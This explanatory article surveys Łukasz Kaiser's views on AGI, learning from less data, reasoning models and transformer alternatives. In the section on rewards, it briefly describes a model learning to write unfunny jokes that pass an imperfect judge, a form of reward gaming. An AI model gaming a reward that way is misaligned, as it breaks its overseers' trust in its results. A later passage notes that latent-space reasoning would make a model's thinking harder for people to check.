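# Łukasz Kaiser on what general AI would take and how soon its abilities will come

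## Who Kaiser is and why he avoids the term AGI

Łukasz Kaiser is a Polish computer scientist who works on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. He and seven co-authors wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT and most other current language models. He later worked at OpenAI on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Since the autumn of 2025 he has spoken publicly several times about where AI is heading. He helped build two of the main methods now in use, which gives his views some weight but does not by itself make him good at predicting where those methods will lead. Interviewers tend to ask him about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. Definitions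 differ, and Kaiser does not like the term.

### Career

Kaiser came to AI from mathematical logic. According to OpenAI's *Learning Powerful Models* (2025), the record of a talk he gave to the company's Forum community, he earned an MSc at the University of Wrocław and a PhD at RWTH Aachen in 2008, then held a tenured research post at University Paris Diderot. He worked on logic and automata theory, the study of abstract machines and what each kind can compute. He told the audience that he had first wanted to build a brain with computers, but that few people took doctorates in neural networks at the time. He still classifies neural networks by how much memory and how many steps they can use, much as an automata theorist would. The pace of AI was new to him. He said a researcher can leave automata theory for a few years and the problems may still be there.

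He joined Google in late 2013 and became part of Google Brain, its deep learning group. Besides the transformer paper, he co-authored TensorFlow, a widely used system for building and training neural networks, and in 2019 he worked on programs that learn to play Atari games by first learning to predict how the game will respond. Most of the transformer authors had founded AI companies by the time NVIDIA brought them together on stage in 2024, but Kaiser had gone to OpenAI. TeamDay's *Lukasz Kaiser* dates the move to 2021, though it is a machine-written profile and not a strong source for the date.

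OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in the autumn of 2024, after what Kaiser described as a few years of work. Accounts of his role vary. OpenAI credits him with co-inventing reasoning models, while TeamDay says he led the team behind o1. *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), the software company Pathway's announcement of a debate in which he took part, also lists ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-5 among his co-inventions. Large teams built all of these systems, so OpenAI's more modest wording is the safest. Kaiser himself called the work of making powerful models trainable "a huge effort by the whole community."

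### His public statements, and who employed him

Most of what Kaiser has said about the future of AI comes from five public appearances between October 2025 and June 2026. His employer at the time of each one matters, because a researcher at OpenAI has reasons to speak well of its models and cannot disclose everything he knows about them.

For the first three he was at OpenAI. The company introduced him as one of its research scientists in October 2025, and *The Brain Behind OpenAI & Google* (2025), the notes to his December interview on the Jon Hernandez AI Podcast, lists him as a lead researcher there. It is less clear whether he was still there in 2026. Pathway wrote in May that he "has worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Google Brain", which could describe a current or a past job. A month later the podcast host Jacob Effron, in Unsupervised Learning's *AI Research Legend’s Honest Assessment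 of Where We Are*, called him a "former researcher at both Google Brain and OpenAI". Neither Kaiser nor OpenAI appears to have announced a departure, so it remains unconfirmed. If he did leave, it was probably in the first half of 2026. Effron also describes him as an enthusiastic daily user of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

| Date | Occasion | Employer | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI Forum talk | OpenAI | Full transcript |
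| November 2025 | MAD Podcast | OpenAI | Recording |
| December 2025 | Jon Hernandez AI Podcast | OpenAI | Recording, notes with timestamps, machine-written summary |
| 5 May 2026 | San Francisco debate on transformers | Unclear | Organiser's announcement |
| 3 June 2026 | Unsupervised Learning | Formerly OpenAI, according to the host | Recording, host's notes |

The Forum talk is the best source for quotations, but the transcript needs some care because software evidently produced it. It has "scaling clause" where Kaiser must have said "scaling laws". Summaries are much less reliable. In the short summary OpenAI printed above the transcript, Kaiser consistently stresses that AI should stay beneficial and accessible to all. In the talk itself, he mentions safety once, in an aside about self-driving cars, and comes closest to discussing access when he remarks that university laboratories can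 now take part in reasoning research more easily. A third party's summary of a long interview deserves at least as much caution, since even the host organisation's summary differs this much from what Kaiser said.

Pathway, which develops a rival to the transformer, staged the May debate as a mock boxing match, with a "clapometer" to decide the winner. The advertised opponents included Llion Jones, another of the transformer's inventors, who now works on possible successors at his company Sakana AI. The format may have influenced the positions Kaiser took.

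### Training and generalization

Kaiser uses a few technical terms in much of what he says about the future. Pre-training is the first stage in making a language model. The model starts with random internal numbers and learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Kaiser said that for ChatGPT, this text was almost all of the internet.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after pre-training. The model tries things, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. To train a reasoning model on mathematics, for example, developers give it a problem, let it write out its working and answer, and have a checker compare the answer with the correct one. If they match, training makes whatever the model did to get there more likely. In October 2025 Kaiser described the usual recipe as "a lot of pre-training, and then a lot of RL", and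 expected the boundary between the stages to become more of a slider.

Generalization means performing well on cases unlike those in training. Kaiser told a story that illustrates its absence well, although his point was how much training machines need. On his way to a lecture in Berkeley, he took a self-driving car to the metro in San Francisco. The car could not take him over the bridge to Berkeley, whereas a person who had driven as much around San Francisco could, he said, drive anywhere in California. The example is imperfect because a company may keep its cars out of places where they would drive well enough, and Kaiser acknowledged that the operators want to be safe.

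### What he has against "AGI"

Kaiser discussed the term AGI for a little over two minutes of the December 2025 interview. According to TeamDay's *Lukasz Kaiser* (2025), a machine-written summary of the conversation, he dislikes the term and thinks it matters more that AI can now work for hours and produce something useful. The summary does not give his reasons, so any account of them has to be partly reconstructed from what he says elsewhere.

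The term "AGI" never occurs in the Forum talk. When Kaiser described what people hope for from AI, he talked about curing cancer, getting to Mars and building new materials. A student from Cornell gave him an opening to discuss AGI by asking whether pre-training followed by reinforcement learning "can lead to where we want". Kaiser answered that it depends how general one considers the recipe to be, then moved on to which data to use at which stage.

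He is also careful about terms that lack a definition. His talk relied on two ideas, how computationally powerful a model is and how learnable it is. He said that the first is mathematically precise, but that the second is "far less precise" and still has no really good theory. Someone who says this about one of his own central concepts could easily be impatient with the term AGI, since researchers have never agreed on what it means.

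Kaiser may also avoid the term because of how he sees the field's history. Around 2014, when an earlier design called the recurrent neural network began to translate well, some people thought it might be "the last model we need". Kaiser now sees it as one step in a series, in which researchers keep finding ways to train more powerful kinds of model. The term AGI implies an endpoint, which fits badly with that view. He is not entirely consistent, though, because in the same talk he called reasoning beyond mathematics and code, for instance about physical things and social situations, "the final frontier".

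His reluctance was unusual for someone at OpenAI. The company wrote AGI into its charter, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the researcher Szymon Sidor spent part of a company podcast episode, *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead*, explaining the idea. Such reluctance is more common in the wider field. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to make the term usable by dividing AGI into levels, and others have argued that AI research should stop treating AGI as its guiding goal.

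### Tasks, jobs and the charter

Kaiser prefers to talk about tasks, such as preparing a tax return. A job, such as being an accountant, combines many tasks with responsibility for the results. According to TeamDay, he believes that current reasoning models can probably do most tasks people do at a computer, such as writing and programming, but that AI will not replace whole jobs immediately and that physical work will take longer.

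The distinction is sound, but it is less reassuring about employment than it may seem. If ten accountants at a firm each spend nine tenths of their time on tasks that a machine can do, the machine cannot do any accountant's whole job, but the remaining work would fill only one full-time post. Unless the firm finds more clients, it has little reason to keep the other nine.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of the whole economy at once, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A hypothetical case shows how this definition differs from Kaiser's question. Suppose a system can do everything an accountant does at a computer, including reconciling accounts, preparing tax returns and emailing people about missing invoices. The same system cannot make an omelette when it controls a capable robot in a stranger's kitchen.

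By the charter's definition this is not AGI, because accountancy is only one occupation. Whether it can cook hardly matters, since cooking at home is unpaid and professional cooks account for a small part of the economy. So a system could fail at cooking, which most adults can do, and still qualify if it did enough other paid work.

The charter's short definition does not specify how to count the work a system covers. Suppose the system were extended to all the computer work in an economy of 100 people, of whom 45 work at screens for $80,000 a year and 55 work with their hands for $40,000. It would cover 45% of the work counted by workers, and so not be AGI, but 62% counted by pay ($3.6 million out of $5.8 million), and so be AGI. If cheap machines then cut the price of that screen work to a tenth, its share of the total would fall to about 14%, and the system would no longer meet the definition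 by pay, although it could do exactly what it could before.

Kaiser's question avoids this trouble because it doesn't require a total. The system can work for hours on the accounts and produce something useful, but it can't do so in the kitchen. His question still leaves some things unsettled. A program that spends six hours on a reconciliation that takes an accountant twenty minutes has also worked for hours, so the time a person would need for the task would be a better measure than the machine's running time. "Useful" also has to be defined, since accounts with one wrong figure may be worse than none. And a yes wouldn't show whether the system generalizes. An accountant copes with a new client's strange bookkeeping in much the way a cook copes with strange cupboards, but a system that has practised only on tidy ledgers might fail at both.

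Some people will object that giving up the term makes forecasts harder to check. If someone publicly predicts AGI by 2030, critics can return to the prediction that year. A prediction that AI will do more and more useful work is harder to prove wrong, because it comes true by degrees and some supporting example will always turn up. A forecaster who talks only about tasks can also choose the ones that machines are about to master.

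However, a forecast of AGI can be checked only if it defines AGI clearly. In the economy of 100 people, someone who bet on AGI and someone who bet against it could both claim to have won. A forecast about a task can include a date and a pass mark. For example, a few auditors could check a forecast that by the end of 2027 a system will prepare a hundred small-business tax returns from raw bank records, with no more errors than licensed accountants make on the same returns.

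The reply is the stronger argument, but it helps only forecasters who supply such details, and Kaiser often does not. TeamDay attributes to him the belief that models can probably do most computer tasks already, but this claim includes no threshold for success. He came closer in October 2025, when Eduardo Sontag, a professor at Northeastern University, asked when ChatGPT would work with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Kaiser thought that ChatGPT could probably run Lean already but would not be very good at it. He expected coming versions to get "quite good", and hoped to see this within a few months. He had named a task and a rough date, and to make the forecast a proper test he would only have had to add how many theorems the model should prove, and from which set.

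## His argument that progress means learning from less data

Kaiser organised his October 2025 talk around the question of whether machines can learn from less data. He expected some listeners to find this an odd place to start, since many people in the field ask instead how to use more chips or how to combine text with images and sound. He warned that his picture of progress was too simple to be fully true.

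In OpenAI's transcript, Kaiser begins by observing that people learn from little data, which was the point of his story about the self-driving car that could not take him over the bridge to Berkeley. Scientists also have little data to learn from, because they always work on something new. A mathematician may find only three or four papers about the objects she wants to study, whereas programming competitions have perhaps 100,000 earlier examples. So if AI is to help cure cancer or design new materials, it will have to learn from very little too. Kaiser thinks this takes models with more computational power, meaning more memory and more steps to spend on an input. The hard part is making such models learnable, so that people can train them from data in practice.

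Kaiser borrowed a picture from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with one circle for powerful models and another for learnable ones. Some 15 years ago, he said, some people still thought the circles did not overlap. They even had theorems that a very powerful model will either memorize its training data and do nothing useful beyond it, or be nearly impossible to train. Sutskever's 2014 work on deep recurrent networks produced the first overlap.

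Some of these steps are better supported than others. Data are scarce for a new mathematical object or a rare disease, but particle physicists and geneticists often have more than they can analyze. The step from less data to more computational power is a conjecture, which Kaiser himself called "not the complete answer".

Kaiser did not name the car's operator, but it was very probably Waymo. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, reported that California's regulators did not finish approving the company's service for the rest of the Bay Area until August 2026. So when Kaiser took his ride, the car was not allowed to go to Berkeley, however well it might have driven there. But the bridge is also a freeway, and Waymo has had trouble on freeways. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, described cars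 going astray in construction zones and a six-week recall to update their software. In November the state ordered Waymo off California's freeways, after what the company called recent encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Most licensed drivers can find their way through an arrangement of cones they have never seen before, so on balance the news since his ride supports Kaiser's reading.

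### Memory and steps in three kinds of model

Kaiser compared three kinds of model by what each can spend on a text of *n* tokens.

| Model | Memory | Work | Parallel? | Learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Fixed | Grows with *n* | No | Any data |
| Transformer | Grows with *n* | Grows with *n*² | Yes, in training | Any data |
| Reasoning model | Grows with *n* plus the chain | Grows with the square of that total | No, it writes one token at a time | Answers that a checker can mark, after pre-training |

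A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a single list of numbers, its state, from each token to the next. At every step it uses the new token to update the state and gives a probability for each possible next token. Everything it retains has to fit in the same list, whether it has read 100 tokens or 100,000.

A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each token and combines information from these lists using a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network computes three more lists, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it to get a score for each, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and passes on the weighted sum of the values. The network doesn't have to compress the text into a state of fixed size, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

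A reasoning model is usually the same transformer, but it can write a chain of thought before it answers. If the input is 1,000 tokens long, there are 1,000 × 1,000, or about 1 million, pairs of tokens. If the model then writes a chain of 20,000 tokens, the total is 21,000 tokens and about 441 million pairs. (Each token is compared only with earlier ones, so the real number of comparisons is about half in both cases, and the ratio barely changes.) The memory has grown 21-fold and the work 441-fold for the same question. The chain's length is also set by the model, so a hard problem can get more of both. In practice, the chips' memory sets a limit, and the model has to write the tokens one after another.

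Computational power in this sense concerns how a model's resources grow with text length, and the more powerful model may do less arithmetic on a short text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) gives the number of operations as roughly *n*²*d* for an attention layer and *nd*² for a recurrent layer, where *n* is the number of tokens and *d* is the length of each token's list of numbers. In the paper's basic model, *d* was 512. For a sentence of 40 tokens, attention takes about 0.8 million operations and recurrence about 10.5 million. Attention takes more operations than recurrence only when the text has more than 512 tokens. On single sentences, the transformer's advantage is that it can look at every earlier word directly.

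### How a model learns to write the chain

Ordinary training makes tiny adjustments to the numbers inside a network, in whichever direction reduces the error. This does not work directly on a chain of thought, because the model has to choose separate words, which can't be adjusted slightly. Developers instead use reinforcement learning, in which a checker grades only the final answer, so nobody has to write a chain for the model to copy.

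Since the process no longer depends on smooth adjustments from end to end, the chain can also include calls to outside tools. Kaiser gave the example of asking when the San Francisco zoo opens today. An older model had to have memorized the hours, which may have changed since, and would need to memorize every other zoo's hours to answer for other cities. A reasoning model can learn to search the web, read the zoo's page and report what it finds. It needs some practice with awkward cases, such as a page in another language or a first search that finds nothing, but then the same strategy works for any zoo.

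This saving depends on someone having published the answer, as the zoo did with its hours. Searching does not help the scientists Kaiser had in mind, who are working on questions that nobody has answered yet. He gave a better example later in the talk. A colleague gave a reasoning model a mathematics paper and asked it to improve the theorem, and the model found a better bound in 17 minutes, working from that one paper and what it had already learned.

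### Sentence parsing

Kaiser's first evidence was parsing, which means dividing a sentence into its nested phrases. The standard training set has only about 40,000 sentences, from the *Wall Street Journal*. He said that transformers outperformed recurrent networks there "by a lot". He had worked on both kinds of network. *Grammar as a Foreign Language* (Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues, 2014) introduced the recurrent parser in the comparison. The scores below, from Vaswani and colleagues, combine the share of true phrases that a parser finds with the share of its own phrases that are right. A perfect score is 100.

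| Parser | 40,000 sentences | With about 17 million more |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 88.3 | 92.1 |
| Transformer | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Recurrent grammar model | 91.7 | Not in the comparison |

"By a lot" here means three points over a plain recurrent network. A group of such networks working together had already reached 90.5, less than a point behind the transformer. The recurrent grammar model, which has the structure of phrases built into it, beat the transformer. Its success suggests that giving the learner a better starting point is another way to learn from few examples.

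Still, the table supports Kaiser's claim about data more strongly than his remark did. The transformer's lead was 3.0 points on the small training set and 0.6 on the large one. Scores near 100 leave less room for a lead, but that does not explain the whole difference, since the transformer cut the shortfall from a perfect score by about a quarter on the small set and by about 8% on the large one. On the small set, switching from the recurrent network to the transformer raised the score nearly four fifths as much as 17 million extra sentences had raised the recurrent network's. Kaiser thought people had missed this result. He raised it in a talk in April 2024, months before OpenAI released a reasoning model, according to Pathway's *The Future of Large Language Models by Lukasz Kaiser and Jan Chorowski* (2024).

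### School and competition mathematics

Researchers can also make a transformer more powerful by adding layers. Larger models perform better, but they need more data, roughly in proportion to their parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Some researchers had at first hoped that larger models would need less data, but Kaiser said this largely did not happen.

He illustrated the problem with GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. As he remembered it, models of the time reached about 35%, and the trend suggested that 60% would take hundreds of trillions of parameters. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which Kaiser co-authored, gave a figure of 10 quadrillion parameters (10¹⁶) for 80%. The two figures are roughly consistent. If GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 35%, the paper's figure implies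 that each tenfold increase in size adds about 9.5 points, so 60% would take about 80 trillion. OpenAI reported when it released the problems that a small group of children aged 9 to 12 had scored 60% on a test from the collection.

Cobbe and colleagues also found two ways to get better results without a larger model. One was to let the model write out its working. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems this way, but only 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer alone. The other was to train a second model, a verifier, to judge solutions. The first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier picked the best. With this help, the small model slightly outperformed one about 30 times its size. Both methods use more computation on each question, in line with Kaiser's theory. But when there were too few training problems, the verifier seemed to memorize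 the answers, and the extra computation brought no benefit.

The forecast about size was wrong by a factor of millions. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score rose from 44.6% to 68.2% after training on problems and solutions generated by a larger model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Adding a verifier raised the score to 80.1%. Two thirds of the total gain came from more data. Cobbe and colleagues had also estimated that GPT-3 would need at least 100 times as many training problems to reach 80%. The GSM8K results therefore support Kaiser's view that size was not the only way forward, but they don't show that the alternative needed less data.

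His last example was the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students. He said GPT-4 scored about 13%, o1-preview 56% and o1 83%, and that models in late 2025 scored over 90%. The first three figures match those in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), but there the older model is GPT-4o and the scores are majority votes over 64 attempts. On a single attempt, the scores were 9.3%, 44.6% and 74.4%. The improvement is large by either measure, so the voting doesn't explain it.

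Outsiders cannot check how much data the training took. Kaiser said the mathematics and coding problems used for reinforcement learning were not very few, but "not that much data" compared with the whole internet. OpenAI called the training "highly data-efficient" but did not say how many problems it used.

### The data behind the small final stage

Kaiser acknowledged the main weakness of this evidence, which is that a reasoning model cannot start from random numbers. It starts from a pre-trained model that has already read much of the internet, though he would like to be able to start from weaker ones. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 therefore shows what a model can learn from a little more data after it has already learned from a lot, not what it can learn from a little data alone. As far as the public evidence goes, reasoning models save data only in the last stage of training.

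In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that models have not become much better at learning from less data. He estimated that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens uses 100,000 times as many as a person. Patel thinks recent models have improved mainly because companies have given them more and better data. He counts reinforcement learning as a way to produce such data, because developers use computation to generate attempts until a checker finds good ones, then train the model on those.

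Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as data. Patel says that a model may make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. If a company has 10,000 problems and its model tries each one 1,000 times, Kaiser would count 10,000 pieces of data and Patel would count 10 million. Kaiser's count seems the right one if the aim is to do science, because the number of cases is limited however many times a model attempts each one. But each attempt also has to be marked, which makes the saving in data least certain in the fields where Kaiser most wants it. A program can mark 10 million answers to mathematics problems overnight, but a doctor with 40 patients who have a rare disease cannot test 1,000 treatments on each.

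Patel also answered three common defences of the models' need for so much data. The first is that evolution has pre-trained us. He replied that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store what a model of several terabytes has learned. The second is that children see and hear a great deal, but people born blind or deaf become just as intelligent without much of that input. The third is that the brain is simply bigger. He answered it with the standard scaling formula, in which a model's error is a fixed minimum plus one term that shrinks with size and another that shrinks with data. In a well-balanced model the two terms are about equal, so an infinitely large model could reach the same error with the data term doubled. Since that term falls roughly as the 0.3 power of the data, doubling it would cut the data needed by a factor of 2 to the power 1/0.3, or about 10, while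 the gap between models and people is in the thousands at least. Kaiser would presumably agree, since he says that adding layers saves little data.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the same month, defends the machines at greater length, mainly by arguing that people seldom learn anything from scratch. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours after nearly two decades of learning about objects, movement and other people. In one experiment it cites, researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could not recognise them, and the time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. A strong language model can likewise pick up a new notation from one example, because it has already learned most of what it needs.

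This reply explains some of the gap but doesn't answer Patel's best point. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, yet companies still hire hundreds of experts to teach a pre-trained model a single office skill. A model can learn a notation from one example in a conversation, but that is different from acquiring a lasting skill. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in the comments. He wrote that no known general method could train on videos, books and virtual worlds for 18 years and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The post's author conceded that some ideas are still missing.

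The post supports Kaiser's central conjecture, though. Most of the methods it describes save data by spending more computation. One program, EfficientZero V2, learns to predict how an Atari game will respond and uses those predictions to plan, much like the programs Kaiser worked on in 2019. After about two hours of play, it beats the human benchmark on a typical game. The post also suggests that self-driving cars need so many miles because their networks have to fit on a small onboard computer. Byrnes expects the opposite, that a better algorithm would make human-level AI possible on a single gaming chip. Neither side can settle this yet. Kaiser was unsure in June 2026 whether transformers can generalize as people do, according to the notes from Unsupervised Learning.

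One can also accept that machines learn inefficiently but deny that it matters. Patel pointed out that a company trains a model once and can spread the cost over billions of uses, so even a very slow learner may still be worth the money for common office tasks. Kaiser's argument is stronger for science, where the next problem is by definition uncommon. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* suggests a way around even that, in which today's methods would first produce AI that is superb at AI research, and that AI would then invent a learning method that needs far less data. If all science requires learning from little data, as Kaiser holds, the AI would already need the ability that its invention is supposed to provide. But AI research may be an exception, because a laboratory can run thousands of small training experiments and have a computer score every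 one.

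## What he says current systems still lack

Kaiser wants models to learn even from material that no computer can score. In October 2025 he called this "our last main obstacle". He was also unsure how to get models to reason well about physical things, and he listed some engineering limits. Progress on one of these problems would not necessarily help with the others.

### Learning where there is no right answer

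Kaiser calls data verifiable if something can check whether an answer is right. In OpenAI's transcript he explains that a verifier can check whether a whole sentence gives more or less the correct answer, but someone has to have a correct answer to compare it with. He uses "arbitrary data" to mean data of any kind, including conversation and humour, where there may be no such answer.

His example was ChatGPT going to a bar. It would have to talk to a friend it had known for years and to someone it had met an hour ago, and remember what each of them liked. Then it might go on stage and tell an original joke that suited the audience. "Was it really funny? Was it not?" Kaiser asked. Pre-training avoids the difficulty of judging this because the model's guess can always be compared with the actual next word of a text. It can teach a model what jokes look like, but not whether a particular audience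 will find one funny.

Laughter is a kind of reward, but a model can't train on it as it trains on mathematics, because training takes many attempts at the same task and nobody can try 1,000 opening jokes on one audience. Developers could instead train a second model to predict whether people would laugh. Suppose this judge is right 90% of the time and 10 of every 1,000 jokes the first model writes are funny. The judge will pass 9 of the funny jokes and 99 of the others. Training on those 108 jokes helps at first, because 8% of them are funny, up from 1%. But 11 out of every 12 are not, so the model also learns to write unfunny jokes that the judge will pass. Such errors are rare in mathematics, where a program can check an answer by comparing two numbers.

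Kaiser said that reinforcement learning can currently train only on verifiable data, but that overstates the limit. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human preferences. People compared answers, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. This works well enough to make a model more helpful and polite. But developers lack a reward for these qualities that stays accurate through the much longer training that makes a model good at mathematics.

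Some rewards are accurate but arrive late. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on its first reasoning models and left the company around the start of 2026, gave two examples in an interview summarised in Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026). A book may take years to find its readers, and it may take five or ten years to know whether the early decisions in starting a company were good.

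Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, described a standard way to deal with delayed rewards in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (transcript in *Richard Sutton*). A chess program learns to estimate its chance of winning from each position. If it takes a piece and the estimate goes up, the increase rewards the move long before the game ends. Sutton thinks the same method would work for a ten-year business. However, a chess program can keep correcting its estimates with the results of millions of games, while a founder gets one result in a decade. Kaiser also said that researchers have yet to settle how to assign credit to the steps along the way.

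Kaiser wants to solve this problem for science as well as conversation. A program can check the technical steps of a proof, but he said that scientists often choose their direction by intuition and by metaphors from the world around them. He drew snails on his own slides to show how much each type of model carries with it, a metaphor that no program could have marked right or wrong.

### The physical world, images and sound

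Generalization is a different problem from the shortage of rewards, though Kaiser mentioned both in the same part of his talk. A camera can easily check whether a robot has put a cup on a shelf, so rewards for that task are plentiful. But the robot may still drop the first cup it picks up that has an unusual handle.

Kaiser asked in October whether models could learn to reason about physical things and about multimodal data, which combines text with images or sound. He was still discussing both in June 2026. The notes from Unsupervised Learning have the heading "Multimodal Is Still Missing Something" for one part of that conversation, but no explanation of what he thinks is missing. It may be that reasoning models usually reason in words, even about pictures, and words leave out a lot.

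Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun and other well-known researchers are working on world models, which predict what will happen next in a scene. Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*, compared the skill current systems lack with what a baby learns from peekaboo, that a face still exists when hands cover it. Sutton makes a related criticism, that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen in the world in response to an action.

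A humanoid robot that packed car parts on a production line with a 96% success rate would be commercially useful, but this would be weak evidence that it could generalize. The parts and their positions stay much the same all day, and engineers can prepare the robot for them. A 96% success rate is also less impressive over a long task. If a household chore had 20 steps, and the robot completed each one 96% of the time with no chance to correct mistakes, it would finish the chore only 44% of the time. A better test of generalization, much like having Kaiser's self-driving car cross the bridge, would be to move the robot to another factory, with parts it had never handled and no further training, and measure how far its success rate fell.

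Letting a general-purpose language model control a simulated humanoid would be a more relevant test, because developers build such models mainly to work with text, images and code. Any skill the model had at moving the humanoid would have to come partly from other things it had learned. How much the test showed would depend on the commands the model gave, since telling a robot to walk to a table is fairly similar to writing a program, while keeping it upright on a loose rug is a very different task. A total score could also hide how general the ability was. A model that succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts, ten at each of ten tasks, might have mastered six tasks and failed completely at the other four, or it might have succeeded six times in ten at every task, which would be a more general but unreliable ability.

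A simulator leaves out many of the accidents that make the physical world hard. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that robots need real-world experience and will generalize only if their data are diverse. If they are right, a robot's success in one factory or simulator would be weak evidence that it could work in a stranger's kitchen. Tworek expected robotics to have its equivalent of ChatGPT's release within two or three years of January 2026.

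### Speed, memory and the starting point

A reasoning model writes one token after another, so a chain of 20,000 tokens takes over three minutes at 100 tokens a second, and adding more chips does not shorten it much. Kaiser would like models to be able to use all of a company's chips at once. Developers can already run several chains in parallel and choose the best answer, but each chain can't use what the others find. When John Olafinwa, a researcher at Microsoft, asked about this, Kaiser said that a model would have to learn during training how to divide up its thinking. He thought there were some obvious ways to try this, but that nobody yet knew which would work best.

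The second limit is the context, the text that a model can draw on while it works, including its own chain of thought. A transformer has to keep the keys and values of every earlier token in the chips' memory. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, they take up about a third of a megabyte per token, or about 42 gigabytes for a conversation of the full 128,000 tokens. Kaiser wished that models could do some of their thinking outside the context.

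He was less troubled by the third limit, the need to start from a pre-trained model. Without one, reinforcement learning would have almost nothing to reward. A network that picked at random from 100,000 tokens would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 10²⁵ attempts. A pre-trained model gets some answers right from the start, and training can build on those. Starting from a pre-trained model also suits university labs, which can take an openly available one and experiment with the reinforcement learning alone.

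### Whether it will take a new architecture

At the end of his October talk, someone asked Kaiser which bottlenecks he saw and how he expected to overcome them in the next two to five years. He named arbitrary data, parallel reasoning and the resources that context requires. He said he was not sure the solution lay in the transformer's architecture. He thought it lay "more in the architecture of the whole system", meaning what the training rewards and how the parts of the learning process fit together.

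By June 2026 Kaiser was leaving open whether transformers can generalize as people do, and whether something else will replace them. This is a separate question from whether better training will let a transformer learn from conversations. Someone can believe that it will and still doubt that any transformer will learn to drive as quickly as a teenager. Kaiser had also warned in October against assuming that any design would be the last, so his emphasis had probably changed more than his view. However, the June notes give the host's account of his doubts, not his own words. If he had left OpenAI by then, he may also have felt freer to express them.

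The debate in San Francisco on 5 May came between the two. The other scheduled speakers were Llion Jones, Adrian Kosowski of Pathway and Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI, which builds small, efficient models. Kaiser was defending the transformer at an event staged by Pathway, a company he reportedly backs and hopes will improve on that design. Pathway does not appear to have published a transcript, and his replies are not on record. But his opponents or their companies have criticised the transformer elsewhere, and he had already commented on most of the same points.

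Jones argued in Munich that January that the transformer was a feat of engineering rather than an architectural breakthrough, according to Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026). He thinks matching human intelligence will take research without a plan, which the industry avoids. His first claim is compatible with Kaiser's views, since much of Kaiser's praise for the transformer in October was practical. It processes all the words of a training text at once, he said, and is in some ways easier to train than a recurrent network.

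Pathway objects to reasoning in words. *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026) introduces an interview with Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, about models that reason in latent space and learn from experience. A model that reasons in latent space passes lists of numbers from one step of thought to the next without turning them into words. This could save a lot of context, which Kaiser had wanted some way to do, but it would also make the reasoning harder for people to follow. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* reports that Jakub Pachocki considers reading a model's chain of thought one of the most promising ways to check its behaviour.

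Pathway's own design, the Dragon Hatchling, stores what it has just read by changing the strength of connections between its artificial neurons. Kosowski and his colleagues reported in 2025 that it performed about as well as a GPT-2-style transformer at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. That is promising, but GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and many designs that do well at small sizes fall behind at larger ones.

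Lechner's company, Liquid AI, mainly objects to how much computation attention requires. Kaiser had conceded this point and said that people worked on it a lot. In some of its models, Liquid AI has replaced most of the attention layers with operations that need less computation and use only nearby words. But these models still keep a few attention layers, so they are closer to a more efficient transformer than to a replacement. None of these criticisms shows that a new architecture would supply a reward for the joke in the bar, which was the problem Kaiser put first.

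### Learning on the job

Sutton, Tworek and Ilya Sutskever all put more emphasis on the lack of continual learning, which was not on Kaiser's October list. A model's internal numbers normally stay fixed once its developers release it, so it does not learn from its work as an employee does.

Sutton has the most thorough objection. He argues that a language model trained to imitate text has no goal and therefore can't tell a good action from a bad one. He also argues that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. Employees, for example, become useful by learning what their clients want and how their company works. Developers can put these details into a model's context, but Kaiser had already complained about the resources that long contexts require. Sutton wants the system to store the details in its weights.

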